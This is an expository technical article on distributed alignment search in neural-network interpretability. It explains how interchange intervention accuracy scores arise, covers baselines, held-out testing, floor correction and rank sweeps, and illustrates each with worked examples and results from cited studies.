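# How distributed alignment search results are tested and reported

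## How a distributed alignment search experiment works and what its score means

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding how a trained neural network solves a task. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. A researcher may suspect that the network computes some intermediate quantity, such as whether two objects match. DAS looks for a few directions in the activations that behave as that quantity should. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. DAS is part of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal program is a faithful simplification of a complicated system. Researchers now use DAS on language models. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of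 Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses it to study how they handle pronouns.

Researchers usually report results as a single percentage, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The pronoun paper gives the common interpretation, that "high IIA means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". That interpretation is safe only if nothing else explains the percentage, and there are many other possible explanations because DAS trains more or less directly on the number researchers later report.

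### From a hypothesis to counterfactual pairs

An experiment starts with a high-level model, the small causal program that the researcher thinks the network may implement. In the hierarchical equality task, for example, the input is two pairs of objects, and the correct output is True when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious program compares the objects in the left pair, compares those in the right pair, and checks whether the two results agree. A network that gets every input right may still reach the answer some other way, so the researcher has to intervene in its computation to test whether it implements this program.

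Each intervention takes two inputs: the base, whose run the researcher edits, and the source, whose run supplies the new value. Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* works through an example with the base BBCD and the source ABCC. In BBCD the left comparison is true and the right one is false, so the program outputs False. In ABCC the left comparison is false. Copying that value into the program's run on BBCD makes both comparisons false, so they agree and the output becomes True. This predicted output comes from the program alone, and together with the base and the source it makes up a counterfactual pair.

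The same operation on the network is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activation at one site, which is a layer and, in a language model, a token position. The researcher then runs the network on the base, overwrites part of the activation at that site with the recorded values, and runs the remaining layers. If the overwritten part encodes the result of the left comparison, the output on BBCD should flip to True.

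Geiger's tutorial includes a network with hand-set weights in which four neurons of the first layer hold the left comparison and the other four hold the right one. Swapping those groups of neurons gives the predicted output on all 2,048 pairs. There is no particular reason to expect training to separate the comparisons this cleanly.

### Why the search rotates the activations

Geiger and colleagues make the point with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes the conjunction (logical AND) of two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so that both hidden neurons hold a mixture of the two:

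H1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

H2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The network outputs H1 + H2 − 1.8, and a positive number counts as true. It is right on all four combinations of the two inputs. The high-level model has one variable for each input and outputs true when both variables are true.

If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying the first variable makes both variables in the program true, so the predicted output is true. In the network, the base run has H1 = −0.34 and H2 = 0.94, and the source run has H1 = 0.60 and H2 = 1.28. Overwriting H1 alone gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is false, so a researcher who tried only single neurons would wrongly reject the hypothesis. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that are exactly x1 and x2. Replacing the first with its value from the source run and rotating the state forward again gives an output of 0.08,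 which is true, as the program predicts.

The general recipe is to rotate the activation, swap the first k coordinates, and rotate back. The number k is the rank of the swapped subspace. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, write the edited state in a form that leaves out the coordinates nobody touches:

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Here h_b and h_s are the activations at the site in the base run and the source run, and P is a matrix whose k columns are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Multiplying h_s − h_b by Pᵀ gives the difference between the two activations along each of those k directions, and multiplying the result by P converts it back into a change in the activation. The part of the activation perpendicular to the k directions keeps its value from the base run. In the conjunction network, k is 1 and P is the single column (0.94, 0.34). If k equals the full width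 of the layer, PPᵀ is the identity matrix and the edited state is h_s.

### Fitting the rotation

The right angle is known in advance for the conjunction network, but DAS has to learn it in other networks. The researcher freezes the network's weights and applies the edit to each training pair. The loss is the cross-entropy between the output after the edit and the output that the high-level model predicts, so it falls as the predicted output becomes more probable. Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation. Geiger and colleagues keep the rotation matrix orthogonal throughout, so it turns the activation space without stretching it.

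Tanyel and Ayvaz stress that DAS fits the effect of the edit, while a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a variable off the activations, fits the activations themselves. This makes DAS attractive because a variable that a probe can read may play no role in the output. It also means that any direction that moves the output the right way can be a solution to the search, regardless of why it has that effect.

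The researcher has to choose the site and the rank, because gradient descent does not learn them. Laird's *Distributed Alignment Search* (2024) describes choosing the rank in the standard method as an exhaustive search, repeated for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. The learned subspace can be large. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic, and the learned subspace took up just over half of the activation's dimensions in both models it examined.

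In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) use the term alignment map for any invertible function that turns activations into coordinates matched to high-level variables. Standard DAS allows only rotations, so it assumes that each variable occupies a flat subspace. Geiger and colleagues expected that more flexible maps might sometimes fit better, but left them for later work.

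### What the score counts

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of counterfactual pairs on which the edited network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. Geiger and colleagues define it over every combination of base and source inputs, but in practice researchers score a sample. A score of 100% over every combination means the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network under that alignment. In the theory, a lower score represents a degree of approximation. Geiger and colleagues put more weight on how rival high-level models rank against each other than on any single score.

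Papers use different criteria for whether a model gave the predicted output. The usual test checks the most likely next token. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare only the source's answer and the base's, and count a pair as a success when the source's answer scores higher. In the arithmetic study, the generated answer must be the exact counterfactual number. Random guessing would succeed half the time with two possible answers but almost never with a multi-digit number, so an IIA of 50% could be no better than chance in one paper and far above it in another.

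Researchers therefore need baselines to compare the score with. The no-intervention floor is the network's IIA without any edit. Whole-state patching copies the entire activation at the site from the source run, without any training. A matched random subspace has the same rank and site as the learned subspace. It matches the rank, layer and operation, but not the share of the activation that the subspace carries, a limitation that *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges in its own random control. An untrained network has the same architecture as the network under study but randomly initialised weights.

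The conjunction network is small enough to score completely. It has four possible bases and four possible sources, sixteen pairs in all, and working through the published weights gives these results for edits aimed at the first variable:

| Edit | Output for base (0, 1) and source (1, 1) | Correct pairs out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 (false) | 12 |
| Whole-state patching | 0.08 (true) | 12 |
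| Neuron H1 | −0.26 (false) | 15 |
| First coordinate after undoing the rotation | 0.08 (true) | 16 |

The wrong alignment, neuron H1, has an IIA of 94%. It fails only on the pair that Geiger and colleagues chose for their illustration, so a test sample without that pair would have given it a perfect score. Making no intervention already scores 75%. Patching the whole state gets the illustrated pair right but scores no higher than 75% overall, because it copies the second input along with the first, which gives the wrong output on four pairs.

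### The original protocol and its two tasks

Current practice is based on the procedure Geiger and colleagues used in their 2023 paper. They first trained a network until it made no errors on its training or test data. They then used a high-level model to generate counterfactual pairs, swapping in the value of one variable from one source or the values of two variables from two sources. Finally, they fitted a rotation, trying several layers and ranks.

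For comparison, they ran two searches restricted to individual neurons. In the first, a brute-force search, they slid a window of adjacent neurons along the layer and kept the window with the highest IIA. In the second, which they call the localist alignment, they replaced the learned rotation with the nearest map that only reorders neurons or flips their signs. Finally, they fitted a second rotation inside the subspace they had found, to see whether that subspace would split into separate representations of the inputs from which the variable is computed.

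The first task, hierarchical equality, used a plain feed-forward network with three layers of 16 or 32 neurons. Each object was a random vector, so the test set could consist of objects the network had not been trained on. The researchers built 640,000 training pairs and 19,200 test pairs for each high-level model. The main model had both comparisons as variables. They also tried less natural models that solve the task equally well, such as one that stores only the identity of the first object. For the model with both comparisons, the best rotation reached an IIA of 100%, compared with 60% for the best window of neurons and 73% for the localist alignment.

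That gap is good evidence that the relevant structure does not line up with neurons, but weaker evidence about how well a thorough neuron-by-neuron search could do, because the brute-force search considered only neighbouring neurons. The localist alignment, which can pick neurons from anywhere in the layer, scored 13 points higher than the brute-force search.

The second task uses Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), a dataset for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each example is a premise and a hypothesis that differ in one word, where the new word is more general or more specific than the old one. If someone is in a taxi, it follows that they are in a car, so the label is "entails". Negation reverses the direction. If people are not playing sitars, it does not follow that they are not playing instruments, so the label is "neutral". The high-level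 model has two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether the sentence contains a negation. It reverses the word relation when there is a negation.

Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model with 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations, until it solved the task. They edited only one position, the special token whose final state the model uses for classification. Rotating the activations of all tokens together would have required about 15.4 billion parameters. At its best setting, DAS again reached 100%. The neuron-based baselines for this task are harder to assess because the nine brute-force scores in the MoNLI table are identical to the nine in the hierarchical equality table. A copying error seems the most likely explanation, since two such different networks are unlikely to produce identical scores.

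### What else can produce a high score

If a network uses the hypothesised variable and the search goes well, IIA will be high. But a high IIA alone doesn't show that the network uses the variable, because it can arise in at least six other ways, which an evaluation has to exclude.

The most familiar problem is memorisation of the training pairs. A rotation of 768 dimensions has about 295,000 free parameters, and Geiger and colleagues fitted one to 24,000 pairs for the two-variable MoNLI model. With that many parameters, a rotation can fit chance patterns in its training pairs. According to their captions, the original result tables report IIA on training data, although the appendix also plots accuracy on unseen pairs.

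A high no-intervention floor is a more ordinary problem and probably easier to miss. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that if the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is just accuracy on the task. Pairs whose swap should leave the output unchanged also raise IIA, because any network that solves the task gets them right with no edit. In hierarchical equality, if matching and non-matching pairs are equally common and the researcher draws base and source independently, half of all swaps of the left comparison should leave the output unchanged. The floor is then 50%, and an IIA of 75% can mean that the edit works on only half of the pairs that test it.

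Reporting the best of many noisy scores also overstates what a typical run achieves. The original equality experiment used 54 runs for a single high-level model, covering six combinations of network width and rank, three layers and three random seeds, and each cell of the table reports the best of three seeds. Choosing the best run on separate data deals with both this problem and memorisation. The arithmetic study did this, using 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for choosing among three seeds, and 64 for the final score.

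The alignment map may also do the computation itself instead of finding it in the model. Sutter and colleagues allowed maps other than rotations and reached 100% IIA on language models with random weights, on a task that requires picking the right name to complete a sentence. Those models had learned nothing, so there was no learned variable to find. Rotations are far more constrained than the maps in that experiment, but the concern still applies, since Geiger and colleagues found that IIA on a random network rose once its hidden layer was much wider than its input.

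A subspace can pass the test and still carry other variables, or carry something other than what its label suggests. The supposed entailment variable in BERT split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, which would be unexpected if it stored a yes-or-no relation. Pairs built to test one variable often do not show what else the edit changed. *RAVEL* addresses this concern with a dataset for comparing methods that try to separate the several concepts a single neuron can help represent. It also includes a multi-task form of DAS that looks for subspaces meeting several causal criteria at once.

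Finally, the edit may have effects that the unedited network never produces. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen. Suppose one direction in the activations differs between the base and source inputs but affects nothing downstream, while a second direction could change the output but is the same for both inputs, and so is normally dormant. A swap along the sum of the two directions uses the difference in the first to change the activations along the second. The output then changes as the high-level model predicts, but through a pathway the network was not using. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses the broader problem of edits that put a network into states its own computation would not reach.

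Tanyel and Ayvaz tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on film-review sentences. They found that copying one learned direction of the last state before the output moved the answer about three times as far as copying the whole state did. This excess doesn't affect IIA on pairs where copying the whole state already changes the answer, because IIA depends only on which answer the model gives.

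## Testing on counterfactual pairs the search has not seen

Researchers usually guard against memorisation by scoring the learned subspace on counterfactual pairs that were not used to train it. How well this works depends on how the test pairs differ from the training pairs. They may only recombine inputs already used in training, or they may come from a different programming language. A held-out score can also be high simply because most of the swaps should not change the output.

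### Building the pairs

A common first step is to discard inputs that the network gets wrong. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) keep a pair only if the network answers both the base and the source correctly, each on its own. A failed swap is then evidence against the hypothesis or the alignment, rather than a result of the network being unable to do the task.

The result then covers only the inputs that pass the filter. That hardly matters for one of their tasks, where the network is right more than 98% of the time, but it matters more when the network is often wrong. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) studies language models that write programs and then judge, with a Yes or a No, whether those programs are correct. The models are often wrong, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy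 on correct programs and on incorrect ones) between 57% and 74%. Campos and colleagues trained DAS only on programs that the model judged correctly. For those programs the verdict always matches the truth, so no swap can distinguish a subspace that holds the model's verdict from one that holds some other internal estimate of whether the program works.

The researcher must also decide which swaps to include and in what proportions. Geiger and colleagues balanced their pairs so that each output label was equally common. This prevents an edit that always produces the same answer from scoring above 50%, but it does not determine how many of the swaps should change the output.

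*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* uses pairs that meet tighter conditions. The variable is the carry entering the tens or hundreds column of a four-digit addition. The base and the source have opposite carries but the same answer digit in the column to the right, and the swap should change exactly one digit of the base's answer. For example, the base could be 2314 + 1523 = 3837 and the source 4158 + 2309 = 6467. Both answers end in 7, but only the source carries a 1 into the tens column. Copying that carry into the base should turn 3837 into 3847, while copying the source's tens digit would give 3867, so the pair can distinguish between the two. The study also balances swaps from 0 to 1 with swaps from 1 to 0, because otherwise an edit that always raised the digit by one could score well without transferring any information from the source.

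### Four kinds of unseen pair

A thousand inputs give almost a million ordered pairs of different inputs. Holding out some of these pairs at random is the easiest way to make a test set, but nearly every input in it will also have appeared in training with a different partner. A good score on these pairs shows that the search has not simply memorised particular pairs, but it may still have memorised the inputs. If a site has 4,096 dimensions and the activations for the thousand inputs are linearly independent, then for any set of values, including arbitrary labels, there is a direction along which the inputs take those values. The edit would still have to change the output, but a direction that sorts the training inputs correctly will sort them just as well in new pairs.

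Splitting the inputs first, and pairing them only within each part, removes this possibility. The split also has to keep similar inputs together. In the code study, each model wrote ten candidate programs per problem. Many of those programs are presumably similar, so Campos and colleagues put all the candidates for a problem in the same part.

New test inputs can still share parts with the inputs used in the search. Paris may appear in one sentence in the search and another in the test, or the test may put a new city into a sentence template that the search used hundreds of times. A subspace could then depend on the particular cities or on the template's wording. Only a test with new entities or new templates rules this out, and the RAVEL dataset has held-out versions of both. Such overlap can easily remain, as in the original natural language inference experiment, where Geiger and colleagues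 put new words into sentence templates from the training dataset to build pairs for the model that stores only a word's identity.

The most demanding test changes the process that generates the inputs, for example from Python code to Java code. A subspace that passes cannot depend on a regularity found only in the training distribution. A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may compute the variable differently, or not at all, on the new inputs.

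None of these tests rules out a subspace that works through a normally dormant pathway, because such a pathway can respond to unfamiliar inputs as reliably as to familiar ones.

The 2023 paper does not make clear whether its main scores come from unseen pairs. Geiger and colleagues built test sets for both tasks, with 1,920 or 1,000 pairs for each high-level model of the language task, but the captions of their results tables refer to training data. If the captions are right, the two headline scores of 100% measure fit to the training pairs.

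Testing on unseen pairs makes little difference for hierarchical equality. The widest layer in that experiment has 32 neurons, so the rotation has at most 496 free parameters, and the search fitted it to 640,000 pairs. Memorisation therefore cannot explain a perfect score. The rotation for BERT has many times more free parameters than there are training pairs, so testing on unseen pairs matters much more for that result.

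### Correcting for the no-intervention floor

Testing on unseen pairs does not solve the second problem, that an unedited network already gets some pairs right. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, using a task based on Alchemy, a benchmark in which potions change the size, shape or colour of stones according to hidden rules. The network sees examples of these changes and has to predict what a potion will do to another stone. The rules have three components, with 109, 48 and 32 possible settings. The base and the source differ in one component, and DAS looks for a ten-dimensional subspace that represents that component.

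Changing one component sometimes leaves the correct prediction as it was. Mittal and colleagues therefore scored held-out pairs of rule settings twice, with and without the edit, and reported a corrected score:

corrected IIA = (IIA − floor) / (1 − floor)

Corrected IIA is 1 for a perfect edit, 0 for an edit that does no better than no edit, and negative for one that does worse. By this measure, Mittal and colleagues could produce the predicted answers by editing a modified network, but could not do so in a standard transformer. The modified network had to pass everything it learned from the examples through a bottleneck.

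Suppose the floor is 0.6 and the IIA is 0.8. Out of 1,000 pairs, the unedited network gets 600 right, leaving 400 for the edit to fix. The corrected IIA is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the edit achieves half of the possible improvement, a much weaker result than 80%.

The improvement is a net figure, however. A gain of 200 pairs out of 400 could mean that the edit fixed 200 and broke none, or that it fixed 260 and broke 60. A net figure can hide a lot in the conjunction network, where the predicted output differs from the base's own output in four of the sixteen pairs and matches it in the other twelve.

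| Edit | IIA | Corrected IIA | Correct among the 4 that should change | Correct among the 12 that should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Whole-state patching | 75% | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Neuron H1 | 94% | 0.75 | 3 | 12 |
| First coordinate after undoing the rotation | 100% | 1 | 4 | 12 |

Whole-state patching and neuron H1 each fix three of the four pairs. Whole-state patching also breaks three pairs that were already right, so its corrected score is 0, while H1's is 0.75. Reporting the last two columns separately takes no extra work and avoids this confusion.

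The floor also depends on the test set, so raw scores from different papers are hard to compare. For example, if a subspace succeeds on half of the swaps that should change the output and gives the correct output on all the others, its IIA is 80% on a test set with a floor of 60% and 50% on one with a floor of 0%.

### What a null result on 64 pairs shows

In the arithmetic study, every swap should change a digit, so a network that keeps giving the right answer to the base problem scores nothing. The floor is effectively 0, so raw IIA needs no correction.

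The study fitted Boundless DAS to two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after supervised fine-tuning and the other after further training on preferences and on problems with checkable answers. The search screened four layers and two positions in the model's written working. For both versions it selected layer 7 at the position just before the model works out the target column. The table gives IIA on the tuning pairs, which were used to pick the random seed, and on the 64 held-out pairs. The 95% intervals are exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals calculated from the published counts.

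| | After fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions swapped, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| IIA on tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| IIA on held-out pairs | 1.6% (1 of 64) | 12.5% (8 of 64) |
| 95% interval for held-out IIA | 0.04% to 8.4% | 5.6% to 23.2% |
| All other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |

Even at the top of the wider interval, the edit fails on more than three quarters of pairs like these, so 64 pairs are enough to reject the claim that either subspace reliably controls the carry. In the fine-tuned version, the edit also altered digits that should have stayed the same in 24 of the 64 answers, and it produced the predicted answer once.

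The comparison between the two versions is less reliable. One success against eight gives a p-value of about 0.03 on Fisher's exact test, if the two sets of results count as independent samples. That is weak evidence that the final model is easier to edit, and the difference hardly matters when both success rates are this low.

Overfitting could explain the low scores. A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, far more than 1,024 training pairs can determine. The tuning scores are about as low as the held-out ones, so the low held-out scores do not come from choosing a random seed that happened to do well on the tuning pairs. The search did not fit the rotation to the tuning pairs, however, so it may still have overfitted to the training pairs. IIA on the training pairs would show whether the search failed there too or found a rotation that worked only on those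 pairs, but the table of DAS results does not include it.

Two other experiments in the same study make it less likely that a simple failure of the search fully explains the result. In the first, linear probes predicted the incoming carry at the end of the prompt with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written working, the probes did little better than that guess. The second experiment copied the entire layer 27 activation for the eight tokens before the target column, which required no training. On a separate set of 64 pairs, this never produced the complete predicted answer, although 92% of the answers kept all their other digits.

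The carry may be spread over more tokens or layers than these edits covered, or the model may store it in a form that no flat subspace captures. The study's discussion adds that the site may be wrong, the optimisation may have failed, or the model may not use a carry at all, and that the experiments do not distinguish these possibilities. The result is therefore strong evidence against two particular subspaces but only slight evidence about whether the model uses a carry.

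Sixty-four pairs would be much less useful for a score in the middle of the range. At an IIA of 50%, the 95% margin is about 12 percentage points either way. The margin falls to about 3 points with 1,000 pairs and to 0.7 with the 19,200 that Geiger and colleagues describe. Correcting for the floor also widens the margin. With a floor of 60%, a margin of 12 points in the raw IIA becomes about 30 points in the corrected score.

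All of these margins assume that the pairs are independent, which they are not if the same input appears in many of them. In one experiment, Li and colleagues made swaps between all pairs of 512 prompts, more than 260,000 swaps counting both directions, but the uncertainty still depends largely on the number of prompts. Campos and colleagues dealt with a similar issue by resampling whole programming problems when they calculated their intervals, so that related programs stayed together.

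### Moving to another language or benchmark

The code study is an indirect test under distribution shift. Campos and colleagues used DAS to find a six-dimensional subspace that controls the model's verdict on a program. The swap should flip the base's answer when the base and source have different verdicts, and leave it unchanged when they agree. Held-out IIA reached 0.95 at the last layers they tried in Qwen3-Coder-30B.

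The researchers then asked whether the same subspace could help predict when the verdict is right. They trained a simple classifier, which they call a value probe, to read the verdict from the six coordinates, and treated higher confidence as a sign that the verdict was correct. They measured how well this worked with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. For the language test, they used the same problems in Python, C++ and Java and split them the same way in all three, so a problem in the Python training set never appeared in the Java test set.

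For Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC of the value probe on the subspace fell only from 0.76 to 0.73 when the language changed, while that of a probe on the full activation fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Value probes on random six-dimensional subspaces at the same layer reached only 0.48 to 0.61 after the same change, so the advantage depends on the subspace's direction and is not explained by its small number of dimensions.

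Transfer between benchmarks was harder. When the researchers trained on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and tested on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that call software libraries, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.49. Training on BigCodeBench and testing on LiveCodeBench gave an AUROC of 0.70. In the second model, gpt-oss-20b, the learned subspace had no reliable advantage under either kind of shift.

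The gpt-oss results also show that IIA and predictive value can diverge. At layers 17 to 21, IIA was between 0.91 and 0.95, but the value probe scored 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages, no better than random subspaces. At layers 11 and 13, IIA was only 0.54 to 0.64, yet the learned subspaces did better than random ones. If half the test pairs had matching verdicts, the floor would be 0.5 and the corrected IIA at those two layers would be between 0.08 and 0.28.

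DAS may still have found the right subspace at layers 17 to 21, because a subspace can control the verdict perfectly without containing any information about whether it is right. For the same reason, the good result for Qwen3-Coder does not show that swaps would still work in a new language. A more direct test would be to freeze the rotation learned on Python programs and measure its IIA on pairs of Java programs.

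### Failures that an average hides

An IIA of 78% could mean that swaps fail occasionally on every kind of input, or that the hypothesis holds perfectly for some inputs and fails for others. Li and colleagues separate these cases with an interchangeability graph, in which each input is a point. They swap the aligned subspace between each pair of inputs in both directions, and draw an edge only if the network gives the predicted output both times. When the high-level model has several variables, the swap has to succeed for all of them.

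An edge is present only if the interchange intervention succeeds in both directions, so the graph's density (the share of possible edges that are present) is usually lower than the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). If the two directions fail independently, an IIA of 90% gives a density of 81%.

They then look for groups in which nearly every input has an edge to every other. Finding the largest such group exactly is too slow for big graphs, so their algorithm starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps adding the input that leaves the group densest, as long as the density stays at or above 0.98. It records the largest group it finds, removes those inputs from the graph, and can repeat the search on the rest. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group an unseen input belongs to. This step matters because a high IIA inside a group proves very little when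 the algorithm picked the group for its success.

Their first example is a version of GPT-2, a small, older language model, which they trained to evaluate a logical formula. The formula is true if comparisons A and B are both true, or if comparison C is true. They began with a deliberately crude high-level model whose only variable was the final answer, and DAS found a site with an IIA of about 0.78. The graph split the inputs by whether "A and B" was true. When it is false, the answer equals C, so a subspace that carries only C looks as if it carries the answer.

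A short calculation supports this reading. Each comparison is true half the time. If the subspace carries C, the edited network combines the source's C with the base's "A and B". When the source's C is true, the network gives the predicted answer. When it is false, the network gives the predicted answer only if "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which has a probability of 0.625. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.81, close to the observed score. Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the high-level model and repeated the procedure, which recovered the whole formula.

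The second example tests how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct finds a name in a list. The prompt contains ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about who filled a particular container. The hypothesis is that the model looks up the name by the position of the statement. The researchers copied the whole activation, without DAS. Only 24% of the possible edges were present, but one dense group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last. Most questions about the middle six fell outside it. A classifier using only the position selected unseen inputs with an IIA of 90%. If the four positions are equally common, leaving the activation unchanged would produce the predicted answer for about a quarter of those pairs, so the result supports the hypothesis at the ends of the list.

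In the third, less convincing example, Li and colleagues used the multi-task form of DAS on Llama-3.1-8B to isolate the language that people speak in a city. Held-out IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of the possible edges were present. The algorithm found one group of mainly English-speaking cities and another of mainly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. They conclude that the search had collapsed the language variable into a few coarse clusters.

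An edit with no effect would produce the same groups. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, and the filter has already ensured that the unedited model answers English, so an edit with no effect would succeed on close to 100% of the pairs inside each group. The density also fits this explanation. If successes in the two directions were independent, an IIA of 14.3% would give a density of about 2%. Same-language pairs succeed in both directions with no edit, which keeps the density close to the IIA. The logic example has a milder version of the problem, since the answer is always true in the group where "A and B" is true. Redrawing the graph with no intervention and removing the edges that appear in both versions would leave the edges that depend on the subspace.

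## Varying the rank of the subspace, the layer and the random seed

A DAS score can depend heavily on the layer, the rank and the random seed, which sets the rotation the search starts from. In the 16-unit network for hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 1.00 at the first layer but only 0.57 at the second, with the same high-level model and rank. Changes in the score across settings are useful evidence about the hypothesis. Reporting only the highest score omits that evidence and tends to exaggerate the result.

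### Reading a curve of IIA against rank

Training cannot change the IIA at rank 0 or at full rank. At rank 0 the edit copies nothing, so the IIA equals the no-intervention floor. At full rank the edit is whole-state patching, whatever rotation the search has found. In the conjunction network, which has two hidden neurons, the IIA for the first variable is 75% at rank 0, 100% at rank 1 and 75% at rank 2.

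The rank at which a curve levels off is the smallest sufficient rank, meaning the fewest dimensions with which the search could produce the predicted outputs. If the site also carries other information that affects the output, the curve should fall again towards full rank, because the edit starts to copy that information too. If the curve stays level up to full rank, copying the whole activation works as well as copying the subspace, so the pairs give no evidence that the search has separated the variable from the rest of the activation.

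### The original sweeps

Geiger and colleagues report rank as "intervention size", the number of dimensions given to each high-level variable. The main model for each task has two variables, so the two subspaces together have twice that many dimensions.

| Task and layer | Intervention size | Dimensions for both variables | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality, layer 1 | 1 | 2 of 16 | 0.88 |
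| | 2 | 4 of 16 | 0.97 |
| | 8 | 16 of 16 | 1.00 |
| MoNLI, layer 9 | 64 | 128 of 768 | 0.96 |
| | 128 | 256 of 768 | 0.99 |
| | 256 | 512 of 768 | 1.00 |

At size 8, the two subspaces together fill the equality network's layer, so when a pair swaps both comparisons, the edited activation takes eight dimensions from each source and none from the base. The perfect score shows that the search could divide the layer into two halves that behave like the two comparisons, but not that a comparison needs eight dimensions. One dimension each already gives 0.88, so most of the effect probably lies in far fewer than eight. No sizes between 2 and 8 were tested, so it's unclear where the score levels off.

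The gap is bigger in the language task, where the smallest subspace tested had 64 dimensions even though both variables are yes-or-no. For the simpler high-level model with only the entailment variable, IIA at layer 9 was 1.00 at all three sizes, so the smallest sufficient rank could be anything from 1 to 64. This matters because the supposed entailment variable seemed to consist of the identities of two words, and a 64-dimensional subspace has plenty of room for those, much more than a subspace of one or two dimensions would.

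IIA can also fall well before full rank. At layer 11, the two-variable model scored 0.92 at size 128 and 0.86 at size 256. A larger subspace can contain a smaller one that works, so a good search should lose little IIA as long as it can fill the extra dimensions with directions that don't affect the output. At size 256, the two variables take up two thirds of the activation, so there may not have been enough such directions. The search may also have settled on a poor rotation.

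### Why a small sufficient rank is weaker evidence than it looks

DAS selects a direction for its effect on the output, and one direction is often enough to control the output however the network computes it. So even if DAS needs only one dimension for a yes-or-no variable, the network may not store that variable as a single direction.

The clearest case is the last layer, where rank 1 is enough for any variable whose swap should produce the source's answer, even if the network never computes that variable. Suppose the task has two answers, A and B, and let u_A and u_B be the weight vectors that turn the final state h into a score for each answer. Leaving aside the normalisation that most language models apply first, the difference between the scores is d·h, where d = u_A − u_B. Swapping the coordinate along d gives d·h its value from the source run, so the edited network gives the source's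 answer every time.

Some pairs prevent the search from succeeding by copying the source's answer. With the base BBCD and the source ABCC, both inputs give False, but the swap should give True. Testing earlier layers also helps, although the search can still find a direction there that later layers happen to be sensitive to.

A low rank limits memorisation by reducing the number of free parameters. Many rotations pick out the same subspace, so a subspace of rank k in d dimensions has only k(d − k) free parameters. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 4,095 parameters at rank 1, 65,280 at rank 16 and a maximum of about 4.2 million at rank 2,048. Even a single direction has four times as many free parameters as the arithmetic study had training pairs.

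### Sweeping the rank, fixing it at one or learning it

A sweep produces the whole curve but requires a separate search for every rank at every site. *Interpretability at Scale* points out that a complete sweep of 1,024 dimensions would take 1,024 searches. In practice, researchers try a handful of ranks and may miss structure at the ones they skip.

Fixing the rank at one takes less compute and gives a single direction that is easy to inspect and reuse. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, mention several examples, including a direction that controls how sensitive a family of models is to context. But a low score is ambiguous, because the variable may be absent or may need more dimensions. A variable with four unordered values, such as which of four options is correct, can need up to three dimensions. In the 16-unit equality network, fixing the rank at one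 would have given 0.88 and missed the perfect score.

Boundless DAS, which learns the rank, gives each variable a run of consecutive rotated coordinates between two adjustable boundaries, b₁ and b₂, and copies only a fraction of each coordinate from the source:

mᵢ = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β)

Here i is the coordinate's position, σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β controls how soft the boundaries are. With boundaries at 0 and 100 and β = 5, the edit copies 73% of coordinate 95 and 27% of coordinate 105. At β = 0.5, it copies almost all of coordinate 95 and almost none of coordinate 105. Gradient descent can move the boundaries while they are soft, and training gradually lowers β to sharpen them. For evaluation, the method rounds every fraction to 0 or 1.

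*Interpretability at Scale* applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a task that asks whether a price lies between two bounds. The best high-level models check the price against one or both bounds. In a sample of 100 runs, the successful ones used 5–10% of the activation for each variable, and IIA held steady as the subspaces shrank. That would be roughly 200 to 400 dimensions for a yes-or-no variable, but the paper's figure measures width as a share of half the activation, so the actual dimension counts may be half as large.

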